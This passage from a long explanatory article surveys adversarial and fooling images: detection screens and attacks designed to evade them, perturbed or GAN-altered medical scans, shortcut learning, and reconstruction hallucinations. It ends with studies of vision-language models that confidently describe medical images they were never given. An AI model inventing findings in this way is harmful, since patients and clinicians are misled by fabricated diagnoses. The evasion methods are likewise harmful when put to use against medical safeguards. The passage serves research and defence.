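The simplest screen rejects pictures whose highest confidence is low, so it doesn't catch pictures made to have high confidence. Another screen, the energy score, uses the logarithm of *e*^*s*₁ + *e*^*s*₂ + … + *e*^*s*ₖ, the sum that softmax divides by. Class scores of 2, 1 and 0 give 2.4, while −98, −99 and −100 give −97.6, although the confidences are the same. The energy score can therefore detect a picture that fits every class badly. But a search that raises the score for "lion" also increases the sum, so the pictures it produces tend to score like familiar ones.

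Other screens look at the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer. The program averages these numbers over the training pictures of each class and measures how far a new picture is from the nearest average. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, study the most common version, the Mahalanobis distance. If *φ*(*x*) is the list of numbers for picture *x* and *μ*_c the average for class *c*, the distance is

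$$d_c(x) = (\varphi(x) - \mu_c)^{T} \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (\varphi(x) - \mu_c)$$

where *Σ* describes how much the numbers normally vary within a class, and vary together. Suppose there are only two numbers, which vary independently, with typical spreads of 0.5 and 3. A picture that is 2 away from the class average on the first and 3 away on the second has a distance of (2/0.5)² + (3/3)² = 17. The first difference counts for much more because it is unusual.

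Müller and Hein found that, in many networks, this method gives short distances to pictures that produce small numbers in this layer, whether or not the pictures are familiar. Black and single-colour pictures often produce small numbers, so they can pass the screen. Müller and Hein propose rescaling each list to length 1 before measuring, so that only its direction counts. This improved the results consistently across 44 ImageNet networks. The best network still let through 18.4% of the pictures in NINCO, a collection of ordinary photographs of things outside the ImageNet classes, which nobody had adjusted to pass the screen.

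Borji tested all three kinds of screen on the photographs turned into noise, with thresholds that rejected 5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. The confidence and energy screens rejected none of the altered pictures, while the Mahalanobis screen rejected all of them. On a small vision transformer, the Mahalanobis screen rejected only 43% to 50% of them, so its success depends on the network.

### Attackers who know the defence

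Borji then gave the attacker one more piece of information: that a Mahalanobis screen was in use. The new search minimised

$$-\log p_y(u) + \lambda \, d(u)$$

where *u* is the altered picture, *y* the label to keep, and *d* the distance that the screen measures. The search also had to keep *u* far from the original photograph. With *λ* at only 0.001, the share of altered pictures that the screen rejected fell from 100% to 0%. The network still gave every picture the intended label, and the pictures were as heavily altered as before. The attack also worked against a second screen fitted to different photographs, so the attacker needed to know what kind of screen it was but not its exact settings.

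The first search was not set up to evade the screen, because the quantity it minimised did not include the screen's output. Its pictures happened to produce unusual activations inside the network, and the perfect detection rate reflected only that. A test with an attacker who knows about the screen checks whether any picture can fool the classifier and also get past the screen, and whether a search can find one.

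JPEG compression stopped most of the OpenCLIP dots from working in the *SPOOK* experiments, but the search for those dots had not allowed for compression. When Borji included heavy compression in a different search, 99% of the altered pictures survived it. The two results are not directly comparable because the pictures and networks were different, but they fit the idea that a search can find patterns that withstand a known treatment.

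Compression also makes gradients misleading because it rounds numbers, so a slight change in a pixel often does not change the rounded result. A gradient search can then fail even if many fooling images exist. Borji avoided this by calculating the gradient as if there were no rounding. Searches that use only a classifier's outputs, such as evolution and SPOOF, do not depend on gradients, so they offer a second check.

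More recent screens can still be fooled. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) uses several noisy copies of each picture to make the screen harder to mislead. On CIFAR-10, under an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 2/255, the screen ranked an unfamiliar picture as stranger than a familiar one about 78% of the time. This fell to about 72% at 4/255 and 57% at 8/255, slightly better than chance. At 8/255, a threshold that passed 95% of familiar pictures also passed about 88% of unfamiliar ones. Using 25 noisy copies instead of 5 made almost no difference.

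An outside attacker may not know which screen a system uses, and this can make an attack take more time or resources. But a result that depends on secrecy holds only until someone discovers or guesses the screen, and the usual screens are few and well known.

### Proven limits on confidence

A mathematical proof would settle the matter for every possible attacker. Rashid and colleagues designed an extra class with such a guarantee. An ordinary class score is a weighted sum of the numbers *g*ᵢ in the second-to-last layer. The score of their extra class uses the squares of those numbers:

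$$s_{\text{extra}}(x) = \sum_i w_i \, g_i(x)^2 + b$$

where all the weights *w*ᵢ must be positive and *b* is a constant. In a piecewise linear network, multiplying a picture by a large number *α* eventually makes the ordinary scores grow in proportion to *α*, while the extra score grows in proportion to *α*². The extra class therefore wins in the end, for almost any starting picture. This removes the unlimited confidence that Hein and colleagues had proved for ordinary networks of this type.

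The guarantee may hold only when *α* is very large. Suppose the score for "lion" is 0.3 × *α* and the extra class's score is 0.0001 × *α*². At *α* = 100 the scores are 30 and 1, so "lion" wins easily, and the extra class overtakes it only above *α* = 3,000. A picture's values cannot grow that much and remain valid. For valid pictures, the method relies on training the extra class with examples of unfamiliar pictures, and the proof does not show how well this works. To cover fooling images, a proof would have to limit the classifier's confidence on valid pictures, including nearly black ones.

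### Generative classifiers

Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a generative model might reject a square of dots as too unlikely to occur. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes several ways to do this and a problem with each.

Some models calculate a picture's probability directly, often by predicting each pixel from the previous ones. According to Salehi and colleagues, such models can give abnormal pictures a higher probability than normal ones. One likely reason is that plain pictures are easy to predict. In a nearly black picture, the next pixel is almost always black, whereas the next pixel in a photograph of a lion could have many values. Over 150,528 values, small differences in predictability add up to an enormous difference in the picture's probability. If this explanation is right, this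 defence would work especially badly against SPOOF's pictures.

An autoencoder compresses a picture and tries to rebuild it. If it was trained only on normal pictures, a large difference between the original and the copy should indicate that the original is abnormal. But it also rebuilds some abnormal pictures well, and a perfect copy shifted by a single pixel counts as a large error. Another method searches for the input that makes an image generator produce the closest match to the picture, but it relies on generators that are often unstable to train.

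Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, can also serve as classifiers. The program adds noise to a picture, has the model remove it once for each class name, and chooses the class that gives the smallest error. This only compares classes, so a square of dots that fits every class badly is still assigned to one of them. To reject the picture, the program must also check whether the smallest error is unusually large, which requires a threshold, as the other screens do. An attacker who knows about this check can search for pictures that also keep the error small. Newer generative models may well be harder to fool, but the fact that they produce realistic pictures is not evidence of it.

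### Several networks at once

Many patterns fool only one network, so a system could run each image through several networks and accept a label only if they agree. This should work against an attacker who has just one of the networks.

An attacker who can query all the networks can search for an image that fools them all. Nguyen and colleagues did this with three networks for 231 of the 1,000 classes, with an average confidence of 90%. Each network's confidence was therefore at least 70%, since the other two could contribute no more than 100% each. The median confidence over all classes was still lower than for AlexNet alone, so combining networks made the search harder, although some of the difference could be because the search ran for 1,000 fewer generations.

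Two of the three networks, AlexNet and CaffeNet, have nearly the same design, and all three were convolutional networks trained on the same photographs, so the test is weaker evidence about networks that differ more. A convolutional network and a vision transformer trained on different pictures might share fewer weaknesses, although each would still have to give every picture some label unless it had a way to reject one.

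Combining screens has the same limit. Borji measured Mahalanobis distances at two layers of a network, with several ways of describing normal variation, and included both layers in the search. The altered pictures passed every screen and kept their labels. Each additional network or screen adds a condition the search must meet, and the protection depends on how much those conditions conflict.

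## False findings in medical image classifiers and scan reconstruction

A medical image classifier works like the classifiers described so far, but its labels are diagnoses. Engineers often make one by transfer learning, in which they take a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, replace its last layer and train it further on scans. The network can report a disease the patient doesn't have if the picture isn't the right kind of scan, if someone has altered the scan, or if the network relies on a cue unrelated to the disease. A false finding can also arise earlier, when a computer builds the scan from the scanner's raw measurements.

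### Diagnoses for the wrong kind of picture

The closest medical counterpart of a fooling image would be a square of static or dots that a classifier labels "pneumonia". There seems to be little direct evidence on this, and the most relevant experiment used X-rays of the wrong body part. Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022), in *A knee cannot have lung disease*, tested CheXnet, a 121-layer convolutional network that screens chest X-rays for 14 conditions.

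A patient can have several conditions at once, so CheXnet does not use softmax. It turns each score *s* into a confidence separately, with the sigmoid formula

$$\sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

A score of 3 gives 95% confidence and a score of −3 gives 5%, regardless of the other scores. The network can therefore give every condition a low confidence, which softmax does not allow. Wollek and colleagues also added a fifteenth output, "no finding", for healthy chests.

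They gave the network X-rays of hands, arms and other body parts, 3,860 from each of three collections, and report that it classified all of them as showing lung disease. The network had no output for "not a chest X-ray", so it could not have rejected any picture, and the 100% figure is little evidence of how confident it was. The table has a better measure of how differently the network responded to the wrong body parts. It shows how often several screening methods ranked a random chest X-ray as more familiar than a random X-ray of something else, where guessing would give 50%.

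| Screening method | Various body parts | Arms and shoulders | Children's hands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest class score | 67.5% | 71.6% | 78.6% |
| Energy score | 67.2% | 71.2% | 78.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 97.3% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| Training with photographs as negative examples | 93.8% | 89.8% | 90.3% |
| Training with photographs and other X-rays | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100% |

The network's highest score tended to be lower for the wrong body part, but the scores overlapped too much for a threshold to separate chests from other body parts. For the last two rows, Wollek and colleagues retrained the network with 3,088 negative examples, for which every output, including "no finding", had to be low. A picture then counted as a chest X-ray if at least one output exceeded its threshold. Everyday photographs from ImageNet worked fairly well as negative examples, even though they are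 rare in radiology departments. A narrow set of about 8,000 hand X-rays worked less well. After training on it, the network separated chest X-rays from other hand X-rays perfectly but scored only 71% on the various body parts.

The retraining hardly affected how well the network diagnosed real chest X-rays, except when the negative examples outnumbered them. But all the negative examples and test pictures were ordinary images that nobody had adjusted to get past the screen. The earlier experiments with Mahalanobis screens suggest that an attacker who adjusted an image this way might succeed.

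This kind of mistake can happen in a hospital without an attacker. If a patient has X-rays taken of several body parts, staff can mix up the labels and send a knee X-ray to the lung classifier. Wollek and colleagues are mainly concerned about programs that sort X-rays by urgency, because a knee X-ray with a confident false diagnosis could delay treatment for someone with a collapsed lung.

Other evidence suggests that screening is harder for medical pictures than for the standard test collections. In *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021) compared screens based on confidence and found that good results on ordinary pictures did not carry over directly to chest X-rays. The problem also extends to models that draft radiology reports. According to the developers' *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), one such model accepted a synthetic picture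 as a real X-ray and described an apple in it as a breast prosthesis. It kept to this answer with high confidence when challenged. The developers say their full system rejects pictures it identifies as unfamiliar.

These tests do not show how a medical classifier would respond to static or dots. Hein and colleagues' argument about ever brighter pictures gives only a partial answer for a network with sigmoid outputs. As the picture gets brighter, each score eventually rises or falls without limit, so each confidence approaches either 100% or zero. The network could report several diseases or none, depending on which scores rise. A search for dots that raise one disease's score should work much as it does on photograph classifiers, since the networks have the same design, but this is a prediction.

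### Small changes that reverse a diagnosis

There is far more evidence on adversarial perturbations of real scans. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (2019), by Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, shows a photograph of a harmless mole that a network labels benign with over 99% confidence. After a change too small to see, the network labels the same mole malignant with 100% confidence. The added pattern looks like random noise, but a computer calculated it to mislead the network, and it would almost never arise by accident.

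The mole comes from earlier experiments by Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), described in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. The researchers trained three ResNet-50 networks to give yes-or-no diagnoses, one for diabetic eye damage in photographs of the retina, one for a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one for melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. They altered each test picture in 20 gradient steps. They also tried visible patches, made in the same way as the toaster sticker. As a control, they pasted in patches made from the real picture that the network had most confidently given the desired diagnosis. The table shows the networks' accuracy.

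| Test pictures | Eye | Chest | Skin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible change, made for this network | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible change, made for another network | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch from a real picture | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Optimised patch, made for this network | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Optimised patch, made for another network | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

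With only two possible answers, an accuracy of 0% means that the network called every healthy patient ill and every ill patient healthy. Its average confidence was 100%. Patches from real pictures had much less effect, so the optimised patches must have contained something more effective than a good example of the disease.

The changes also transferred well to the other network, but its identical design made this easier. Finlayson and colleagues argue that such similarity is realistic in medicine, where most successful published classifiers started from one of a few networks trained on ImageNet. They add that technicians take medical images in standard positions and with standard exposure, so an altered scan doesn't have to work from many angles, unlike a sticker on a road sign. Experts also often disagree about borderline cases, so an attacker who altered only those would be hard to catch.

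In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) found that even smaller changes were enough. They trained networks of the same design for the same three diagnoses and allowed each pixel value to change by at most one of the 255 brightness steps. Repeated gradient updates reduced accuracy to zero on eye and chest images and to 0.4% on skin images. With a limit of 0.3 brightness steps, accuracy on chest X-rays was still only 0.6%.

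An ordinary image file stores only whole steps, so rounding would undo a change of 0.3 steps. An attacker would have to alter the pixel values after the computer had loaded the picture, or use a file with finer steps. Many medical files store finer steps, so this is less of an obstacle than for photographs.

Ma and colleagues conclude that medical networks are much easier to fool than networks for ordinary photographs, where they say an attack often needs changes of more than eight steps. Their comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The figure for photographs comes from attacks that aim at one chosen label among many, whereas an attack on a network with two diagnoses has only one wrong answer to aim at. Moreover, Szegedy and colleagues made AlexNet label photographs "ostrich" with an average change of less than two steps.

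Ma and colleagues offer two explanations for the weakness. The first is that medical images can contain fine biological texture over large areas, so a network may be sensitive to many pixels that have nothing to do with the diagnosis. They call this only a partial answer, since photographs can be highly textured too. They favor the second explanation, that the networks are too complex for the task. ResNet-50 was designed for 1,000 classes of photographs, and its middle layers produced much simpler patterns on the medical images. When a network is too complex for its task, its penalty can rise very steeply around each training picture, and they found this when they plotted the penalty around a few examples. However, they used the same large network for every task. Training smaller networks on the same images would test this explanation more directly.

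### Detecting altered scans and reusing one change

The altered images were easy to detect. Ma and colleagues trained a simple detector on the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer, and it ranked an altered image as more suspicious than an unaltered one at least 98% of the time, for all three diagnoses and all four attack methods. A detector trained on one method also recognised images altered by the others. They write that comparable detectors often score below 80% on ordinary photographs.

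Perturbations can be easier to detect in medical scans than in photographs, and one proposed explanation is where they affect the network's responses. In an unaltered scan, the network's later layers respond mainly to a small region, such as the lesion. The perturbation also produces responses in places irrelevant to the diagnosis, and these stand out against the simple normal pattern. In a photograph, the normal response covers a larger area, so a slight disturbance is less obvious.

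The attacks in these tests ignored the detector, and Borji's experiments showed that an attacker who takes a screen into account can get past it. Ma and colleagues expect that attackers could also make better use of the diseased region. *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has since described an attack that concentrates on lesions. So although the 98% is good evidence that the standard attacks leave traces, it gives little reason to expect that a detector would stop someone trying to avoid it.

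An attacker may not need to calculate a new change for every patient either. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, looked for a single perturbation that makes a network fail on most pictures. They demonstrated the weakness for skin cancer, diabetic eye disease and pneumonia, using seven network designs. If *f*(*x*) is the diagnosis for scan *x*, the aim is to find one small change *δ* for which

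$$f(x + \delta) \neq f(x) \quad \text{for most scans } x.$$

The linear account may explain why one change can affect many scans. In a weighted-sum classifier with two classes, the gradient is the same for every picture, so a given change moves every scan equally far towards the same diagnosis. A change of 5 points towards "ill" reverses the diagnosis of every scan the classifier had called healthy by less than 5 points, but only strengthens the diagnosis of scans it had already called ill. A deep network's gradient varies between pictures, but the same change can still work on many scans if their gradients are similar enough.

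Patient scans are usually confidential, but an attacker can calculate such a change from ordinary photographs if the medical network was made by transfer learning, as Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) showed in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*. A likely reason is that the network still processes images much as it did when it classified photographs.

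The size of the effect varies widely between experiments. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* lists earlier results in which a single gradient step lowered accuracy by up to 90% on scans for COVID-19 and by up to 30% on mammograms. The mammograms were severely altered, scoring below 0.2 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical. On scans from a lung cancer screening trial, a gradient step lowered accuracy by 36%, but changing one pixel lowered it by only 2% to 3%. Individual dots thus seem to have much less effect on medical scans than on the tiny CIFAR-10 pictures, though this experiment changed only one pixel, while SPOOF can add hundreds.

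Most of these experiments used convolutional networks designed in the 2010s, so their exact figures may not apply to today's medical models. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) tests common medical classifiers with ordinary kinds of image damage, which it describes as more realistic than worst-case changes. The two kinds of test can give very different results for the same network, as random and selected dots can.

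### Mammograms with tumours added or removed

Invisible changes don't alter the anatomy a radiologist sees, so the radiologist could notice that the diagnosis doesn't fit the scan. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, tested changes that could mislead the radiologist too. They trained generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones. One generator added cancer-like tissue to healthy mammograms, and the other removed cancerous tissue from mammograms that showed it.

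The researchers trained a classifier on mammograms from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. It correctly classified 44 of 74 test images with cancer and 319 of 364 without. They then used a generator to remove signs of cancer from the 44 images and add them to the 319. The classifier reported no cancer in 42 of the 44 and cancer in 209 of the 319. Overall, it reversed its diagnosis for 69.1% of the altered images.

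This failure differs from the mole example because the error is largely in the picture, so a more accurate classifier would not necessarily avoid it. If a generator has drawn something that looks like a tumour, "cancer" may be a reasonable label for the altered picture, even though it is wrong for the patient. The classifier even separated the altered images into "cancer" and "no cancer" more reliably than the real ones, judged by what the generators were meant to show.

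Five breast radiologists then judged whether each of 436 images, half of them fake, was real or fake. Next they studied 100 pairs of real and fake images, each pair shown with a picture of the differences, and then judged another 440 images. The table shows how often they were right.

| Years of experience | Fakes recognised | Real images recognised | All images, before training | All images, after training |
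| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 29% | 94% | 61% | 58% |
| 13 | 51% | 65% | 58% | 57% |
| 12 | 35% | 100% | 67% | 75% |
| 7 | 71% | 94% | 82% | 82% |
| Under 1 | 44% | 61% | 53% | 46% |

Guessing would give 50% in the last two columns. One radiologist did well and the least experienced was close to guessing, but the other four showed no sign of doing better with more years of experience. Zhou and colleagues regard the training as promising because some radiologists recognised more fakes after it, but overall accuracy clearly improved for only one of them. After training, the radiologist with 13 years of experience recognised 65% of the fakes, up from 51%, but only 49% of the real images, down from 65%. This suggests that the radiologist had become more inclined to answer "fake" rather than better at telling the two apart.

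The radiologists judged single images at reduced resolution, whereas in a hospital they could compare earlier scans and read the patient's notes. Zhou and colleagues found that the fakes often looked genuine, but they did not ask the radiologists for a diagnosis, so the study did not measure how many fakes would have led to a wrong one.

### Diagnoses from irrelevant cues

A classifier can also give a diagnosis for the wrong reason without any tampering. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes a deliberately absurd test in which researchers trained convolutional networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The study used more than 25,000 X-rays, according to Medical Economics (2024), and ZME Science gives the accuracy as 73% for beer and 63% for beans.

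Knees contain no medical information about what a person eats or drinks. The networks used other differences between the pictures, such as the X-ray equipment and the markers that each clinic puts on its images. ZME Science reports that networks could identify the clinic with 98.2% accuracy, the patient's sex with 98.7% and their race with 92.1%. Each of these may be related to diet.

As an invented example, suppose two clinics have the same number of patients, and 80% of patients at the first avoid beer but only 40% at the second do. A network that recognises the clinic can predict "avoids beer" for everyone at the first and "drinks beer" for everyone at the second. It would be right for 80% and 60% of patients respectively, or 70% overall. Predicting "avoids beer" for everyone would be right for only 60%, so recognising the clinic improves accuracy by ten percentage points without using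 any information about the knee.

Researchers call this shortcut learning. Like the bamboo that helped a network recognise giant pandas, such a cue works on test pictures from the same collection. It misleads the network when the link between cue and answer changes, for example at a new hospital. Adversarial perturbations are different because the network may do well on every ordinary picture and fail only on altered ones.

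Dartmouth Health reports that attempts to remove known cues in the knee study were only marginally successful. Brandon Hill, one of the researchers, says that a network prevented from using one cue would learn another it had not used before, and that networks could learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

*A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* cites studies in which pneumonia detection varied considerably in accuracy between hospital systems, and in which models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays could rely on cues other than the disease. Such a model can do very well in its first tests and still be of little use elsewhere.

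Some surprising predictions are not shortcuts of this kind. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes networks that estimate age, sex, smoking status and blood pressure from photographs of the retina, and others that recognise a patient's racial identity from chest X-rays. Blood pressure could plausibly leave marks on the retina, but a prediction's accuracy alone doesn't show whether the network has found a medical sign or a clinic marker. One way to find out is to test the network on patients from other hospitals, where the markers and equipment are different.

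Another way is to change how useful a cue is and retrain the network. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* did this with age. In one large collection of chest X-rays, patients with fluid around the lungs were on average 51.3 years old and those without were 48.2. The researchers widened this gap to 11.2 years by leaving out some older patients without fluid and some younger patients with it. Age was then a more useful cue, and networks trained on this biased collection encoded it more strongly. The researchers could estimate a patient's age from that encoding with an average error of 9.18 years. A network can encode age without using it for the diagnosis, so the method also has to check how the diagnoses change.

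A more recent test changed the scans instead of the training data. *RoentMod* describes an image generator that adds a chosen disease to a healthy chest X-ray. When researchers ran existing models that detect many diseases on the edited X-rays, the models' confidence also rose for diseases that the generator had not been asked to add. This suggests that the models rely partly on signs of one disease to report another. Some of the increase may be reasonable, because diseases can look alike and often occur together. The generator may also have added more than intended.

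### How scan reconstruction can add or erase details

All of these failures start with a finished picture. An MRI or CT scanner does not record one directly. A CT scanner measures how much X-ray radiation gets through the body along many lines. An MRI scanner measures how strongly the picture contains wave patterns of different widths and directions. A computer then has to work out which picture would produce those measurements. If *x* is the true picture and *A* stands for the scanner's way of measuring, the measurements are

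$$y = Ax$$

and a reconstruction program *f* tries to recover *x* from *y*.

Taking fewer measurements makes an MRI scan faster or reduces the radiation from a CT scan, but with too few, more than one image fits the data. *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* explains that the reconstruction program then has to rely on assumptions about what images normally look like. For example, if a scanner measures only that two neighbouring pixels add up to 10, the true values could be 5 and 5, or 9 and 1 if there is a tiny bright spot. A program designed to favour smooth tissue will produce 5 and 5, which erases the spot if it was real, while one designed to favour spots may add one that isn't there.

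Compressed sensing, the established method, assumes that the picture has a simple description in some form and looks for the simplest picture that fits the measurements. A neural network instead learns from earlier scans what pictures usually look like. *Artifacts in photoacoustic imaging* uses "hallucinations" for features that come from the learned part of a reconstruction rather than the measurements, and warns that they can appear when a program relies too much on its training data.

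Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six reconstruction networks. For the first test, they used a computer to search for a change *r* to the picture that makes

$$\lVert f(A(x + r)) - f(Ax) \rVert$$

as large as possible while *r* itself stays small. This resembles the search for an adversarial perturbation, but it measures how much the reconstructed picture changes instead of how much a class score changes. The researchers also added small, clearly visible details, such as playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT", to find out whether they would survive reconstruction. Finally, they gave the networks more measurements than in training. The table shows the main results, with dashes where they do not describe one.

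| Network | Scan | After a tiny change | Small added details | With more measurements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUTOMAP | Brain MRI | Severe errors | Preserved | Not possible |
| Deep MRI | Heart MRI | Severe errors | Preserved | Better |
| MRI-VN | Knee MRI | Severe errors | Partly lost | No better |
| Med 50 | CT | Clear errors | – | Worse |
| DAGAN | Brain MRI | – | Badly blurred | Worse |
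| Ell 50 | CT | – | Lost completely | Much worse |

The largest of three nearly invisible changes made Deep MRI produce an image so distorted that a doctor would probably reject it. The smallest produced a believable but incorrect scan, which Antun and colleagues consider more dangerous because it could lead to a wrong diagnosis. AUTOMAP's errors looked like common MRI noise. As the change grew, a heart symbol the researchers had placed in the brain scan gradually disappeared from the reconstruction.

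Ell 50 is an extreme case, since its training pictures contained only ellipses, and unsurprisingly it could not reproduce letters. Extra measurements reduced quality for a similar reason. A network learns to correct the errors that a particular set of measurements produces, so a different set, even a more complete one, is an out-of-distribution input.

Antun and colleagues noticed that networks that were very stable in one of the first two tests tended to be very unstable in the other. Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose that a scan with a lesion and one without it differ by 5 units, but their measurements differ by only 0.01. A network that reconstructs both correctly has to magnify that difference 500 times, so a disturbance of 0.01 in the right form can add or remove a lesion. A network that ignores differences of 0.01 avoids this, but it will also miss the real lesion.

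### Whether classical methods are more stable

In the same tests, the tiny changes did not affect compressed sensing or related methods. Antun and colleagues concluded that the fault lay with the networks, not the difficulty of the task. They contrasted reconstruction with classification, where the answer must change somewhere between "cat" and "not a cat", so a tiny change will always matter for some pictures. A reconstruction can change smoothly with the measurements, and classical methods with proven stability already existed.

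However, they searched for changes that would disturb a network and then tested the classical method on the same changes. This shows whether the changes transfer from one method to the other, but dots made for one image classifier rarely fool another, even though each is easy to fool on its own. A fair comparison needs a separate search for changes that disturb the classical method.

Later work attacked classical methods directly. *On Instabilities of Conventional Multi-Coil MRI Reconstruction to Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) studied MRI scanners that record with several receiver coils at once, as modern ones do. It found that small adversarial perturbations could also cause large errors in conventional reconstruction, including compressed sensing. *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI* summarises experiments by Darestani and colleagues in which both conventional methods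 and neural networks were sensitive to such perturbations, but the networks were more robust.

The magnification argument applies to any program, learned or not, that recovers details from weak traces in the measurements. The later results are strong evidence that methods other than neural networks are unstable too. The networks' errors can still do harm, and they can differ from those of other methods. A network can fill a gap with realistic anatomy from its training scans, which may be harder to recognise as an error than streaks or blur.

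Combining a network with compressed sensing may help. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) introduced ACID, which does this, and reports that it withstood adversarial attacks, removed all three problems that Antun and colleagues had found, and outperformed compressed sensing alone. Like the defences for classifiers, ACID may still fail against an attack designed for it.

Antun and colleagues did not claim that such errors are common in hospitals, and they suggested large statistical tests to find out how often serious ones occur. These tests would have to cover each network and each scanner setting separately. A computer search produced the worst changes, and ordinary scanner noise or a slight movement by the patient is unlikely to match them. The loss of small details is a more immediate concern because it needs no unusual disturbance. A radiologist who checks an AI diagnosis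 against the scan would not notice the loss, since the detail is missing from the image used for both. Reconstructing the same measurements with a second method could reveal a disagreement, although both methods can miss a detail that the scanner barely recorded.

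## Vision-language models that report findings the scan does not show

A classifier can only choose from its list of diagnoses, but a vision-language model can write answers to questions about a scan or draft a full report. It can therefore describe a tumour in detail when the scan shows none, or when nobody has supplied a scan.

### How a picture and a question become an answer

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design of a vision-language model, in which a small network connects an image encoder to a language model. This network converts the encoder's numbers into the form the language model uses for words, and the program places them before the question. The language model then computes a score for every possible next word, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the program picks a word and repeats the calculation with that word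 added.

A false finding can arise in two ways. The encoder may misread the pixels, or the language model may continue with whatever text usually follows the question. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) give an example of the second in *NoLan*. They showed the open model LLaVA-1.5 a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs. It answered that there were seven, and it gave the same answer without the picture.

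Ren and colleagues conclude that the language model causes most reports of absent objects. They collected questions such as "Is there an elephant in the image?" that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly, and tested its image encoder alone by comparing the picture's embedding with that of a phrase naming the object. The encoder was right 83% of the time. It detected 98.3% of the objects that were there, and 83.7% of its "present" answers were correct. But these figures imply that LLaVA had missed an object that was in the picture in about 82% of the cases, so always answering "present" would have been almost as accurate. Where LLaVA had reported an absent object, the encoder made the same mistake about 85% of the time.

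Their second experiment is better evidence. They compared LLaVA's word probabilities with and without the picture, using a measure that is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The difference averaged 1.20 for correct answers and 0.46 for wrong ones, so the picture had less influence on the wrong answers. However, an unclear signal from the encoder would also make the language model rely more on the text, so the two causes can act together.

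To correct for this, Ren and colleagues double each word's score with the picture and subtract its score without the picture. In an invented example, "seven" scores 3.0 with the picture and 3.5 without it, while "six" scores 2.5 and 1.0. The new scores are 2.5 for "seven" and 4.0 for "six", so the model correctly answers "six". This method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by up to 6.45 percentage points on questions about whether an object is present.

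### Findings for scans that nobody supplied

Asadi and colleagues measured how often models produce mirages, which are descriptions of images they were never shown. They wrote 200 questions across 20 subjects, each referring to a picture, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, and sent them to the models without any pictures. They counted an answer as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing picture nor expressed any uncertainty. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

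The answers were often very specific. GPT-5 identified the tissue on a missing microscope slide as kidney, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle, and each listed features of the tissue it named. Gemini 3 Pro reported a large stroke on the left side of a missing brain scan.

The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times per kind, without attaching any image. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model reported diseases more often in total, including emergencies such as heart attacks. Each request falsely stated that one image was attached. This could happen in a hospital if an upload fails after the software has recorded the attachment, but the results are weaker evidence about requests that mention no attachment.

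The prompt's wording made a large difference. Telling models to rely on the visual evidence, a common instruction in tests of these models, raised most mirage rates to between 90% and 100%. Models noticed the missing picture more often in the companies' chat apps, but mentioning an attachment in the prompt largely removed this advantage.

Some newer versions had higher mirage rates than their predecessors. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) also found no reliable improvement with stronger models, though it shows answers to only a couple of questions. One model, when asked which of four things was visible in a missing picture, named a red and white striped wall, which was not among the options. All the models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for later systems.

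### What high scores without pictures mean

Asadi and colleagues then ran GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six standard sets of questions about images or videos, known as benchmarks. They define the mirage score as

$$\frac{\text{accuracy without pictures}}{\text{accuracy with pictures}} \times 100\%$$

The models' average scores were between 70% and 80%. Benchmark averages ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top of that range.

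This measure does not correct for lucky guesses. The radiology benchmark consisted of 430 yes-or-no questions, so a model that got 70% right with pictures and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of about 71%. Guessing explains less on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical exam questions with five options each. GPT-5.1 got 43.9% of these right without pictures, more than twice the 20% expected from guessing, so the text must have contained useful clues or the model must have been trained on some of the questions.

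The table shows three of the benchmarks. MicroVQA covers microscopy, and MMMU-Pro covers academic subjects. The last column gives accuracy with pictures, counting only the questions that none of the three models had answered correctly without them.

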